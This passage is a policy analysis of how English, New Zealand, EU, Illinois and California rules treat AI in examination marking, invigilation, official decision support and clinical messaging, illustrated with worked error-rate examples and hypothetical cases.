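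This can reasonably be called support, depending on what the board does with the money it saves. A script that the software doesn't flag gets one human reading, as it does today, so no candidate is worse off. Some candidates could be worse off if the board then drops the pre-marked scripts because the software seems to do the same job. Williamson's rule is that the evidence required should rise with both the importance of the examination and the weight of the software's mark in the result, so a program that only triggers a second reading needs less evidence than one whose mark stands.

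### Question writing and invigilation

Ofqual updated its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026. Its basic approach "remains the same", according to a notice that BATOD, the association for teachers of deaf children, relayed in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The changes are mostly in emphasis. Ofqual now talks about efficiency, productivity and growth, and the secretary of state for business joined the ministers who had asked for the paper.

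RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* sorts the possible uses of AI into marking, delivery (including invigilation) and design (including writing questions). RM sells examination software and is adding AI marking to it, so it has an interest in reading the update generously. Even so, it says that invigilation by AI alone still appears to be against the rules, and that some countries will adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements allow.

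When AI is used for invigilation, it can move from supporting staff to judging candidates. If a candidate sits an examination at home, software can monitor the webcam feed for a second voice or eyes that keep leaving the screen. Ofqual told awarding organisations in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules. A hypothetical example supports this position. If 100 of 10,000 candidates cheat, and the software flags 90 of them along with 3% of the honest candidates (297 people), then more than three-quarters of the 387 people flagged did nothing wrong. Some will have looked away to think, or have a condition that makes them move. The software usefully reduces the number of recordings to review from 10,000 to 387, but a person still has to watch those.

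Ofqual applies the same reasoning to software that looks for AI-written coursework. Its advice note of 27 April 2026, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, sets out how awarding organisations should handle such cases. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, they should treat this software as one source of evidence, not the sole basis for a finding, because it both flags innocent students and misses guilty ones.

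Question writing takes a great deal of judgement, but AI may be safer there than in invigilation, because months pass between a draft and the examination, and several people read the paper in that time. An editor can fix an invented quotation in a draft in ten minutes, but one that reaches the examination hall affects every candidate at once, as the Tybalt question did. The benefit of using AI therefore depends on the readers staying as careful as they were when a colleague wrote the questions. Secrecy is also a risk, because a question-writer who pastes a draft into a public chatbot shows a future paper to an outside company.

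Ofqual told a UK Parliament committee in January 2026 that it had taken 26 enforcement actions in the previous year, on all subjects. Its chief regulator wants the limits on AI set out clearly. In a July speech, reported in FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, the chief regulator argued that AI will have an important place "but we must remain in charge".

### New Zealand's pass mark

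In May 2025 New Zealand used automated text scoring to mark more than 55,000 scripts from its national writing test. Students need to pass tests of this kind to earn the main school qualification. People then re-marked over a third of the scripts, choosing those that scored near the pass mark and those on which the software had reported low confidence. The other 35,000 or so scripts were marked only by the software, which would break the rules in England.

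The design works because all that matters is whether a candidate passes or fails. Suppose the pass mark is 20 and the software's scores usually fall within a couple of marks of a careful examiner's (the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two marks).

| Software's score | Chance that the examiner would have failed the script |
|---|---|
| 21 | 31% |
| 24 | 2% |
| 30 | Less than one in a million |

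An examiner's time is better spent re-marking a script with 21 than one with 30, because the student with 30 would pass even if the examiner preferred 27 or 32. If the authorities re-marked every script with a mark from 16 to 24, they would catch nearly all the mistakes that could change a result.

These figures hold only if the software's errors stay within a predictable range. A program can also misread a script completely, for example when a student writes a poem or answers a different question, and the score may then be wrong by 15 marks. The confidence flag is meant to catch these cases. It is a weaker safeguard than the first because it relies on the software to detect its own errors, and Williamson warns that the confidence AI systems report often doesn't match how often they are right.

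New Zealand ran a trial in 2024 before using the software for real results, and two independent reviews followed in 2026. The main figure in such evaluations is usually how often the software and the examiners agree, but with this design that figure can mislead. The next table shows two hypothetical programs. Each marks 55,000 scripts, and people re-mark 19,000 of them.

| Invented example | Program A | Program B |
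|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 19,000 re-marked scripts | 80% | 84% |
| Agreement on the 36,000 other scripts | 99% | 97% |
| Agreement on all scripts | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong results left after re-marking | 360 | 1,080 |

Program B agrees with examiners slightly more often but leaves three times as many students with the wrong result. Agreement matters on the scripts that no person would normally see. Measuring it requires someone to mark a random sample of those scripts, which routine re-marking never does.

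Averages can also hide unfairness to a group whose marks the software gets wrong more often. Researchers usually look for this by comparing the gap between the software's marks and the examiners' marks in each group. Williamson raises a further problem specific to designs like New Zealand's, in which human markers read only the flagged scripts. In practice, two students who sat the same test can be marked by slightly different criteria. If the software is less confident about students whose first language isn't English, more of their scripts will go to human markers. That may well help them, but it could also expose them to the markers' prejudices, so the people running the test would need to keep checking which is happening.

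Two features of English examinations would make this hard to copy. First, GCSEs have nine passing grades. On a hypothetical 80-mark paper, the grade boundaries might be eight marks apart. Every script would then be within four marks of a boundary, so re-marking the scripts near one would mean re-marking nearly all of them. Second, the grade usually combines marks from several papers, so nobody marking the first one knows yet whether the candidate will end up near a boundary.

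The tests differ in content too. Automated scoring was developed for short pieces, often around 300 words, that test how well someone writes rather than what they know. It has long been part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to US postgraduate courses, and of TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Similar tasks recur in these tests, so developers can collect thousands of marked answers to train on. An A-level history paper asks new questions every year about particular events, and there are no marked answers until examiners start marking. This is why general-purpose language models appeal to boards in England, which can give them a mark scheme without training them first. Because of these differences, a history examiner could learn rather little from good results on New Zealand's writing test.

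### The wrong scores in Massachusetts

Massachusetts used AI to score essays in its 2025 state tests. About 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays received the wrong score. When the state corrected the scores, one rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. A teacher in Lowell had noticed that the scores didn't fit her pupils' essays.

The 1,400 essays that the search found after the teacher's report are a little under 0.2% of the 750,000, or about one in 540. This counts the effects of one fault and leaves out essays that the software marked a point too low for ordinary reasons. One in 540 would be a very low overall error rate for marking essays, because two competent people will disagree by a point far more often than that.

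Finding the fault took some luck. If the errors had fallen evenly, a teacher with 25 pupils would see one about every 21 years. Few teachers read their pupils' test essays in the summer, and this one could see the problem only because the score was absurd. If the software had given a 4 instead of a 5, she would probably have assumed that the pupil had had a bad day.

The state's education department said that people gave a second reading to about 10% of the essays the AI had scored. If those essays were chosen at random, there were about 75,000 of them out of 750,000, and they should have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty ones. One likely reason the checkers missed the problem is that such checks look at overall agreement. If people and software differ by a point or more on 20% of essays, another 140 disagreements raise the rate only to about 20.2%, which is too small a change to prompt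 an investigation. A list of the largest disagreements would have shown any essay scored 0 by one and 6 by the other near the top.

The department also sends preliminary scores to school districts each year so that they can report mistakes, and in that sense the system worked as intended. But it worked because a teacher re-read the essays, unpaid and with no duty to do so. A child whose teacher had moved schools over the summer depended on another child's teacher to notice the mistakes.

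Texas has relied on more human reading. When its education agency introduced automated scoring for written answers, it planned in 2024 to have people rescore about a quarter of them, including those the software scored with low confidence. This is similar to New Zealand's confidence flag, but the Texas tests have several performance levels instead of a single pass mark.

### Dividing by task or by consequence

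In England, a person must judge every script, but software may help with related tasks. New Zealand divides the work by how much an error would matter to the candidate. Software may judge some scripts, but people take over where a small mistake could turn a pass into a fail. The European Union's AI Act is closer to England's approach because it treats software that checks a teacher's grading more leniently than software that grades.

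The English and New Zealand rules fail on different scripts. In Massachusetts, an essay that deserved a 6 got a 0. In England an examiner would have read it, and a tired examiner might have marked it badly but would probably not have given a good essay 0. In New Zealand a score of 0 is so far from the pass mark that nobody would re-mark the essay unless the software also reported low confidence, which it may not do when the error comes from a technical fault.

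In England, a pupil who deserves a bare pass but gets a harsh examiner usually keeps that first mark, because most scripts get only one reading and the school may not think of challenging it. Under New Zealand's design, software, which doesn't get tired, would mark the script first, and a person would then read it because its score was close to the pass mark.

Each system could adopt the other's safeguard at modest cost. New Zealand could have people read every script that fills a page but scores close to zero. Exam boards in England could also run software over every script and send an examiner those where its mark and the original examiner's fall on opposite sides of a grade boundary. Ofqual's rule already allows this, as long as the examiner decides the mark.

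## The European Union's exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Union's AI Act, like England's rule on marking, divides work mainly by task. It lists sensitive jobs, such as grading students or deciding who gets a benefit, and puts heavy duties on AI systems built for them. The Act exempts a listed system that does only clerical work and has no material influence on the decision.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the fullest account of this exemption in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The draft classifies dozens of hypothetical products as high-risk or not. Some of these examples may still change, because the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines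 are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can become "high-risk" in two ways, one of which is through product safety law. If EU law requires an outside body to certify a product, and the AI is that product or a safety component of it, the AI is high-risk. Many medical devices need this certification, so an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses might too.

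The other way a system can be high-risk is by having a use listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and migration, and a use that isn't on it can't make a system high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers, the companies that develop them, must manage the risks, document how the systems work and let people oversee them. The organisations that use them also have duties.

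Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Britain's device regulator judges AI scribes in a similar way. To make the test harder to evade, the European Commission will assume that a provider intends high-risk uses if it presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule those uses out. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales examples promote them. A council that adapts an ordinary chatbot to decide benefit claims can take on the provider's duties.

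### The four grounds for exemption

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four grounds. The table pairs each ground with examples from the European Commission.

| Ground | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
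| Improving finished human work | Tidying the language of a manager's completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging a teacher whose grading suddenly changes | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new one |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws and internal guidance on a type of benefit | Answering a legal question about one applicant's claim |

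All four grounds are based on the idea of material influence. A system has no material influence if it does not affect "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". The Commission wants authorities to read the grounds narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

A provider whose system meets one of the grounds for exemption doesn't also have to show that the system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain. Software that puts one medical report in fifty into the wrong folder is still doing a narrow procedural task. How much harm an error does and whether anyone will catch it matter only indirectly.

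The rule on labels makes sense when a visa officer has an hour to read sixty documents. If software marks ten as "useful", the officer will start with those and may never reach the rest. A folder called "supporting evidence" doesn't indicate which documents deserve attention. For the same reason, the software isn't allowed to hide documents or suggest what to do next.

The exemption is harder to justify when software sends applications back. The Commission would allow it for a program that spots incomplete forms so that the office can return them. It treats a program that flags possible irregularities or fraud in benefit claims as high-risk, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. An applicant might wait three weeks in either case. The distinction is still reasonable if the program correctly identifies what is missing, because an empty box is a fact about the form, whereas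 calling a claim irregular is a judgement. But a program that fails to recognise a doctor's letter because it was scanned sideways will return a complete application, and the applicant won't know what to correct.

### Why profiling rules out an exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four grounds. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling, because it doesn't involve a prediction or judgement.

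The Commission thinks that software in education will often profile people. One of its examples is a program that assigns children to schools using their addresses, their siblings' schools and the places available. The Commission classes this as profiling, which rules out an exemption.

The bar also protects the people who make decisions. Software that checks whether a company's interviewers are departing from its hiring policy could qualify as a pattern detector, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. An examination board could run into a similar problem if it used software to find examiners who mark too harshly, then used the results to decide whom to rehire. Monitoring workers' performance is itself on the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission's example of a pattern detector in a benefits office is exempt only if it does not evaluate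 staff.

### Human reviewers and linked systems

Under the draft, a provider can't turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by requiring a person to approve its output. A program that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision. The European Commission reasons that human review doesn't change the system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

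The experiments on automation bias support this rule, and there is no obvious reason to expect a case handler with forty files to clear to resist that bias better than the doctors who took part. A reviewer's role can still help a provider show that the software's task is narrow, and the Commission relies heavily on that role when it considers summaries.

Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. A university might buy one program to extract grades from applicants' school records, another to summarise their personal statements and a third to rank them. If the three work together to influence admissions, the Commission would assess them as one system, and the first two would lose any exemption they might have had alone. A combined system can be high-risk even if one part isn't AI. In one of the Commission's border control examples, an AI program calculates how often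 travellers on each route overstay their visas, and an ordinary rules engine applies the figures to named travellers. The combination is high-risk, although neither part would be on its own.

This matters most for agents, which the Commission explicitly mentions. An agent might open a benefit application, extract the applicant's income, look up the threshold and draft a refusal letter. Each step resembles clerical work, but together the steps decide the claim. The Commission would still allow an exemption for a part that is separate and doesn't contribute to the decision, such as a program that only tells applicants their file has arrived.

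### Grading and the work around it

In education, the high-risk list covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, choosing a suitable level of education, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission counts a system as evaluating learning only if it contributes to a final grade or qualification. A program that gives pupils feedback while they practise is therefore not on the list, but it becomes high-risk if the teacher also uses its reports to set grades.

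| What the software does | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Watches candidates for cheating during an examination | High-risk |
| Assigns applications to "undergraduate" or "graduate" folders | Exempt as a procedural task |
| Averages a student's grades for the year | Exempt as a procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's examination paper for mistakes and unclear wording | Exempt as improving finished work |
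| Flags odd patterns in a teacher's grading for a person to investigate | Exempt as pattern detection |
| Confirms or rejects a supervisor's suspicion of cheating | Exempt as improving finished work |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not on the list |

The exemption for checking an examination paper applies only if the teacher makes the final choices and the software does not change the paper's content or difficulty. These conditions are easy to meet when correcting a misprint but harder when clarifying an ambiguous question, because clearer wording can make the question easier.

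The EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out software that checks homework for plagiarism, because students do homework without supervision and the software runs after they hand it in. But a false accusation of plagiarism in coursework can harm a student as much as one in an exam.

The example about suspected cheating is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A supervisor sees a candidate looking away from the screen, and the software analyses the candidate's typing and mouse movements and reports whether they fit known cheating. The Commission calls this improving completed human work, but the supervisor has only a suspicion, and the report may determine whether an investigation begins. The software also seems to meet the definition of profiling, because it evaluates a named person's behaviour from personal data, yet the draft exempts it without discussing this.

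A practical argument for treating such checks more leniently than software that watches everybody is that a larger share of the people they flag are guilty, though the advantage is probably smaller than the software's overall error rates suggest. Suppose supervisors suspect 100 people, half of whom cheated, and check them with the software from the invigilation example, which caught 90% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3% of honest candidates. At those rates, it confirms 45 cheats and one or two honest candidates, so nearly everyone it confirms is guilty, whereas most of those it flagged when it watched everybody were innocent. But the 3% probably doesn't hold for suspects, because behaviour that makes a supervisor suspicious, such as looking away to think, is likely to trigger the software too. If it flags 30% of the honest suspects, it confirms 15 of them, and a quarter of the 60 people it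 confirms are innocent.

The rule on pattern detection also complicates double marking. Ofqual favours software that marks every script independently and alerts a senior examiner when its mark is far from the human one. The Commission exempts software that compares a teacher's decisions with earlier ones, but not software that infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment. Software that has learned to mark from old scripts seems to do the latter, so on a plain reading an examination board in the EU could use Ofqual's preferred design only as a high-risk system. A provider could argue with some force that the second mark never reaches the candidate and only triggers another reading. The final guidelines could usefully settle the question.

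### The grade calculator

The European Commission exempts an AI grade calculator that computes the weighted average of a student's marks for the year. The teacher then uses the average to reach a final evaluation. This is a strange example of a system without material influence, because the average is very nearly the grade.

The best defence is that a system must affect the substance of a decision to have material influence. Teachers have already judged the student's work, and the school has decided how much each test counts, so the calculator adds no judgement. On this view, a wrong average is a serious error, but a clerical one that anyone can find by redoing the sum.

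That defence works when people have settled all the rules in advance. Suppose a student scores 62, 48 and 71 on three tests that count for 20%, 30% and 50% of the year's grade. The average is 62.3. Now suppose the student was ill and missed the second test. The average is 47.9 if the calculator counts that test as zero, and 68.4 if it spreads the test's weight proportionally over the other two. Both calculations are simple, but the first might fail the student and the second might earn them a good grade. Choosing between them means deciding what the student deserves, which is an evaluative decision.

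A calculator that only applies a school's written rule for absences is probably outside the Act, so it's unclear why it would need an exemption. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and a fixed spreadsheet formula doesn't infer anything.

AI would be more useful for the untidy parts of the job, such as reading a teacher's handwritten marks or working out what "absent, see note" means, but it could make mistakes there that nobody would find by checking the arithmetic. The exemption is sound for the averaging, but it would be better if the Commission limited it to calculators that follow rules set by people and required the software to pass missing or unclear marks to the teacher.

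### Hospital paperwork and the list

Most of the hospital software in the earlier cases doesn't need an exemption, because the list doesn't mention writing consultation notes, drafting replies to patients or choosing billing codes. Such software would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification.

The health uses on the list are narrower. They cover public authorities, or companies acting for them, that decide who is eligible for health care and other essential services. They also cover risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, emergency calls, and systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The European Commission sorts these examples:

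| What the software does | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Decides whether an application for health care needs closer examination | High-risk |
| Decides who gets scarce hours of home care first | High-risk |
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits | Exempt |
| Translates a benefit application | Exempt |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not on the list |
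| Estimates healing time to plan the use of hospital beds | Not on the list |
| Schedules medical appointments | Not on the list |

The Commission leaves appointment scheduling off the list of high-risk uses partly because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies, which is true of most bookings. But a model that predicts who will miss an appointment uses personal data to evaluate people's likely behaviour, which is profiling. The rule that denies the exemption to systems that profile people doesn't cover this model, because the rule applies only to systems on the list. The scheduling methods that gave Black patients longer waits would therefore not be high-risk in Europe, although European laws against discrimination might still apply.

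Software can also do more than one of these things. For example, a booking program might in effect judge how urgent a patient's chest pain is. A public hospital's program that moves sicker patients up a waiting list resembles the high-risk program that allocates home care. The draft's scheduling example doesn't mention either feature, and a provider might describe both the booking program and the waiting-list program as appointment software.

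Emergency calls pose a similar problem. Software that picks out keywords from a caller's speech is not high-risk, but software that tells the call-taker the words suggest a life-threatening emergency is. A program that highlights "can't breathe" in red falls somewhere between the two.

The example about healing time shows why the intended purpose matters. A hospital can use such an estimate to guess when a bed will be free. If a European public insurer used the estimate to stop paying for rehabilitation, as UnitedHealth allegedly did with nH Predict's estimates, the insurer would be using it to decide eligibility for care. The tool would then have a high-risk purpose, and the insurer could become responsible for the tool as if the insurer were its provider.

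The position of private insurers is less clear. The list covers software that assesses a person's risk in order to offer, refuse or price health insurance. A program that judges whether one scan meets the terms of an existing policy doesn't clearly do that. A contractor that reviewed treatment requests for a public insurer, as companies do for Medicare's WISeR pilot, would be acting on behalf of a public authority, so the rules on eligibility would apply. The list also leaves out claims from companies, so a public insurer could probably use AI to check a privately owned hospital's bills without any of the high-risk duties.

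### Summaries for officials

The most important example of exempt software is a program that summarises an application before an official decides on it. The European Commission exempts a program that summarises medical reports for a decision on health benefits. It also exempts one that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, provided the case handler was present and can check the result. For asylum applications, it exempts transcripts, translations and neutral summaries of interviews as preparatory tasks. An asylum summary loses the exemption if it assesses whether the applicant is believable, suggests an outcome, links the story to the legal test, or adds something the applicant didn't say.

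Two of the four grounds for exemption clearly don't apply to such a summary. The summary doesn't improve finished human work, because the official hasn't yet assessed the case, and it doesn't compare past decisions. So it can be exempt only if it counts as procedural or preparatory.

Summaries fit the exemption for narrow procedural tasks badly. The Commission does not allow a program that files asylum documents to omit any items or rank them by importance. A program that cuts a 40-page interview to two pages has to do both, because it must decide which remarks matter and leave out the rest. The Commission nevertheless allows such summaries.

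The exemption for preparatory tasks fits a little better, since summarising comes before the decision. But the Commission expects preparatory output to be a general input that has very little effect on the assessment that follows. An asylum interview is often the main evidence in a case, so a summary of it could affect the decision much more than that.

Suppose a man tells an interviewer that the police arrested him in March, and later says it was May. He explains that he made a mistake converting the date from another calendar, and that May is right. The summary records both dates but omits the explanation. It adds nothing, draws no conclusion and is neutral in tone, yet an official who reads it may conclude that the man changed his story. Another program that flagged the two dates as a credibility problem would have been high-risk.

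The Commission says the official must check the source, so the case handler has to review the relevant information in the medical reports before deciding. This condition would prevent the error in the example, but it also removes much of the reason for buying the software, because an official who reads all 40 pages saves little time. If the official reads only the pages that the summary mentions, they won't find what it left out. The Commission therefore relies on human review here more than its own general rule would suggest.

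It is also unclear how the exemption applies when a program adds false information to a summary. Adding facts goes beyond the exempt task, but classification depends on what the provider intends, and no provider intends its software to do this. Fox and colleagues found verified failures in nearly a third of AI scribes' notes. The rate may differ for asylum interviews, which cover different subjects and often involve an interpreter, but the finding gives little reason to assume that a summary has almost no effect.

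An agency could measure how often relying on a summary changes a decision. In a hypothetical trial, two officials independently decide each of 1,000 applications from the full transcripts and disagree on 150. In another 1,000 similar cases, one official reads the transcript and the other reads only the summary, and they disagree on 190. Because officials sometimes disagree even when they read the same transcript, the 150 is the baseline, and the extra 40 disagreements are a rough estimate of how many outcomes depend on the summary. If the two numbers were the same, the case for an exemption would be strong. The Act doesn't require a provider to run such a trial before claiming the exemption.

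### Who checks the provider

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. Before selling the system, the provider must document the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which ground for exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor its customers have the duties that come with high-risk status.

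This gives providers an obvious reason to judge their own systems leniently. Requiring an authority to approve every document sorter and translation tool in advance would take a great deal of time and mostly confirm that the tools perform only narrow tasks. The Act relies on later checks instead. National authorities can demand the assessment, re-examine the classification and order changes, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The European Commission also encourages customers to look the system up in the database before they buy. But an official who receives a misleading summary has no reason to report it without knowing what is missing, and the applicant may not even know that software wrote it.

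*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, keeps the registration of exempt systems but removes two of the items that providers had to enter. The Commission had proposed dropping registration altogether, but legislators considered it crucial for enforcement and public accountability. The provider keeps the full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. Outsiders will therefore have less information about why a particular summariser is exempt than the original Act intended.

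The regulation also postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up enforcement authorities. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the detailed guidance industry had asked for came in the same week as the delay.

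A high-risk system first sold before the new date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private college could keep using a 2026 grading program for years without the new safeguards, as long as the program stays much the same. But few AI products stay the same that long, and a provider that replaced the underlying language model would struggle to argue that the design hadn't changed.

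## Illinois and California laws that exempt administrative uses

The EU's rules for listed high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027, but two US states already have laws in force that exempt administrative uses of AI. Illinois restricts which tasks psychotherapists may give to AI but lets them use it for office work. California requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message about their health, but not when the message is about an appointment or a bill.

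### What Illinois therapists may give to AI

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed therapists, and classifies their work as follows.

| Category | Definition | Examples in the act | May AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Tasks that assist therapy and "do not involve communication" | Scheduling and reminders, billing and insurance claims, drafting messages about logistics | Yes |
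| Supplementary support | Other tasks that assist therapy without therapeutic communication | Keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data, finding referrals | Yes, with consent if someone records or transcribes the session |
| Therapeutic communication | Any professional interaction intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern | Reflecting a client's feelings, offering empathy, giving feedback on behaviour | No |

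For both kinds of support, the therapist keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". When consent is required, the therapist must explain in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A therapist who types up a session from memory and asks AI to tidy the notes doesn't need consent under the act, because nobody recorded the session.

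The act also bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from detecting "emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The act doesn't explicitly require review of therapy notes, but the therapist is still responsible for them.

The act is carelessly drafted in places. Its definition of administrative support excludes "communication" but lists reminders and messages to clients as examples. A court would probably read the word as therapeutic communication, since the examples make no sense otherwise. The act's list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians, so its limits on AI don't bind psychiatrists. Read literally, the ban on offering therapy without a "licensed professional" would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators surely didn't intend.

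Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes two aims for the law, to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's therapists. The second aim doesn't cover the receptionists and billing clerks whose work the act lets AI do.

A violation can cost up to $10,000, depending on the harm and the circumstances, after a hearing before the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation. No penalty under the act seems to have been reported. Illinois has used other laws against chatbots that pose as therapists. In October 2026 its attorney general joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in the bankruptcy case of the company behind Character.AI, some of whose chatbots present themselves as psychologists. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections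 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states had found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

### California's notice on AI-written messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information". The message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with instructions for reaching a person. The notice goes at the top of a letter, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call.

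California's law exempts two groups of messages from its notice requirement. It defines clinical information as "information relating to the health status of a patient" and excludes appointment scheduling, billing and "other clerical or business matters". Clinics can also omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

AB 3030 does not limit what AI may write, according to LexBlog. A clinic can send a patient an AI-written explanation of a blood test that nobody has checked, as long as it includes the required notice. The state's medical boards handle violations by doctors, and licensed clinics and hospitals are subject to the enforcement rules for their licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024). A psychologist who practises alone seems to fall outside the law, because the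 practice is neither a licensed clinic nor a doctor's office.

The California Legislature's *CA AB3030*, an early draft of the bill, covered any AI-generated reply to a patient online or by phone. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) records the later amendment that limited the notice requirement to clinical information.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a mental health clinic uses a language model to write to its clients, and a psychiatric nurse there prescribes an antidepressant, sertraline. (The Illinois act covers psychiatric nurses but not doctors.)

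In Illinois, a message such as "See you on Tuesday at 10 to review your sertraline" is administrative support, because the act lists reminders. If the software adds "keep taking it until then", the message contains treatment advice. If the software sends it without the nurse, that would probably be therapeutic communication, which the act bars.

In California, the reminder is about an appointment, but the name of the drug reveals something about the client's health. AB 3030 doesn't specify how to treat a message that does both, so a cautious clinic would add the one-line notice. The law doesn't apply if the reminder comes from a fixed template instead of generative AI.

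In the second case, a client writes, "Can I move Thursday's session to next week? I've been having suicidal thoughts and can't face the journey." The software replies with three new dates. In Illinois, offering dates is scheduling, so the reply looks like administrative support. If the software also wrote that it was sorry to hear this, it would be offering empathy in response to distress, which the act classes as therapeutic communication. If it alerted the therapist, it might be detecting a mental state, which the act bars even when a therapist reviews the result. On this reading, replying only with dates carries the least legal risk but is the most dangerous option for the client.

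A defender of the act could fairly reply that the therapist is responsible for every interaction, so ignoring the message would be the therapist's failure. They could add that a filter that forwards every message containing "suicidal" detects a word, not a mental state. This is probably the better reading, but the act doesn't spell it out. The argument is also weaker for more capable software. A model that flagged a client's message reading "everyone would be better off without me" would be much more useful than a word filter, but also much closer to what the act prohibits.

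California's AB 3030 gives a clearer answer but is no safer, because neither state's rule requires anyone at the clinic to read the client's message. AB 3030 applies to what the clinic sends, not what the client wrote, so a reply that only offers appointment dates needs no notice. A reply that mentioned the suicidal thoughts would need one unless a licensed provider had reviewed it.

The third case is a summary of a therapy session, written by an AI scribe. Illinois law lists therapy notes as supplementary support and requires the client to consent to the recording. But therapy notes usually describe the client's mood. The scribe is recording a remark if it notes that the client said "I've felt anxious all week", but it is detecting an emotion if it writes "client appeared anxious" because the client's voice shook. The therapist's approval doesn't make emotion detection lawful. A section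 headed "plan" may be a treatment plan, which is lawful if the therapist approves it. California's AB 3030 doesn't cover the summary while it stays in the record. If the clinic sends it to the client, it needs either a notice or a provider's review.

| Case | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder naming a medicine | Administrative, unless it gives advice | Unsettled |
| Dates offered in reply to a message about suicidal thoughts | Probably administrative; unsettled whether software may raise an alarm | Administrative, no notice |
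| Summary of a therapy session | Supplementary; unsettled for remarks about mood | Outside the law until the clinic sends it to the client |

### Naming tasks, defining subjects or requiring a check

The Illinois law mostly lists specific tasks, so a therapist can look up "billing" without having to interpret anything. The drawback is that a task can stay the same while its contents change, as happens with the rebooking request.

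SB 903, a California bill modelled on the Illinois act, shows how hard such lists are to write. One version defined the "use of artificial intelligence" as administrative or supplementary support and set conditions on that use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) points out that this wording implied no restrictions on handing therapy over to AI entirely. The bill's author agreed to rewrite it.

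Associations of psychologists and family therapists sponsored the bill, arguing that AI can't reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that trained clinicians notice. Mental Health America of California, an advocacy group, also supported it. The state's hospital and medical associations objected that its definitions didn't clearly separate administrative tools from clinical ones, which might put clinicians off useful software. They also worried about the bill's effect on screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, expected the ban on therapeutic communication to cover tools such as guided journaling between sessions. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out the objections about definitions and journaling,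 and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the one about screening and scheduling tools.

Cost and access also matter to patients. The Assembly committee cites research in which nearly half of US adults with mental health needs reported barriers to getting care. Some of them may prefer an imperfect chatbot to waiting for care, and may get no therapy at all under a law that protects them from bad therapy.

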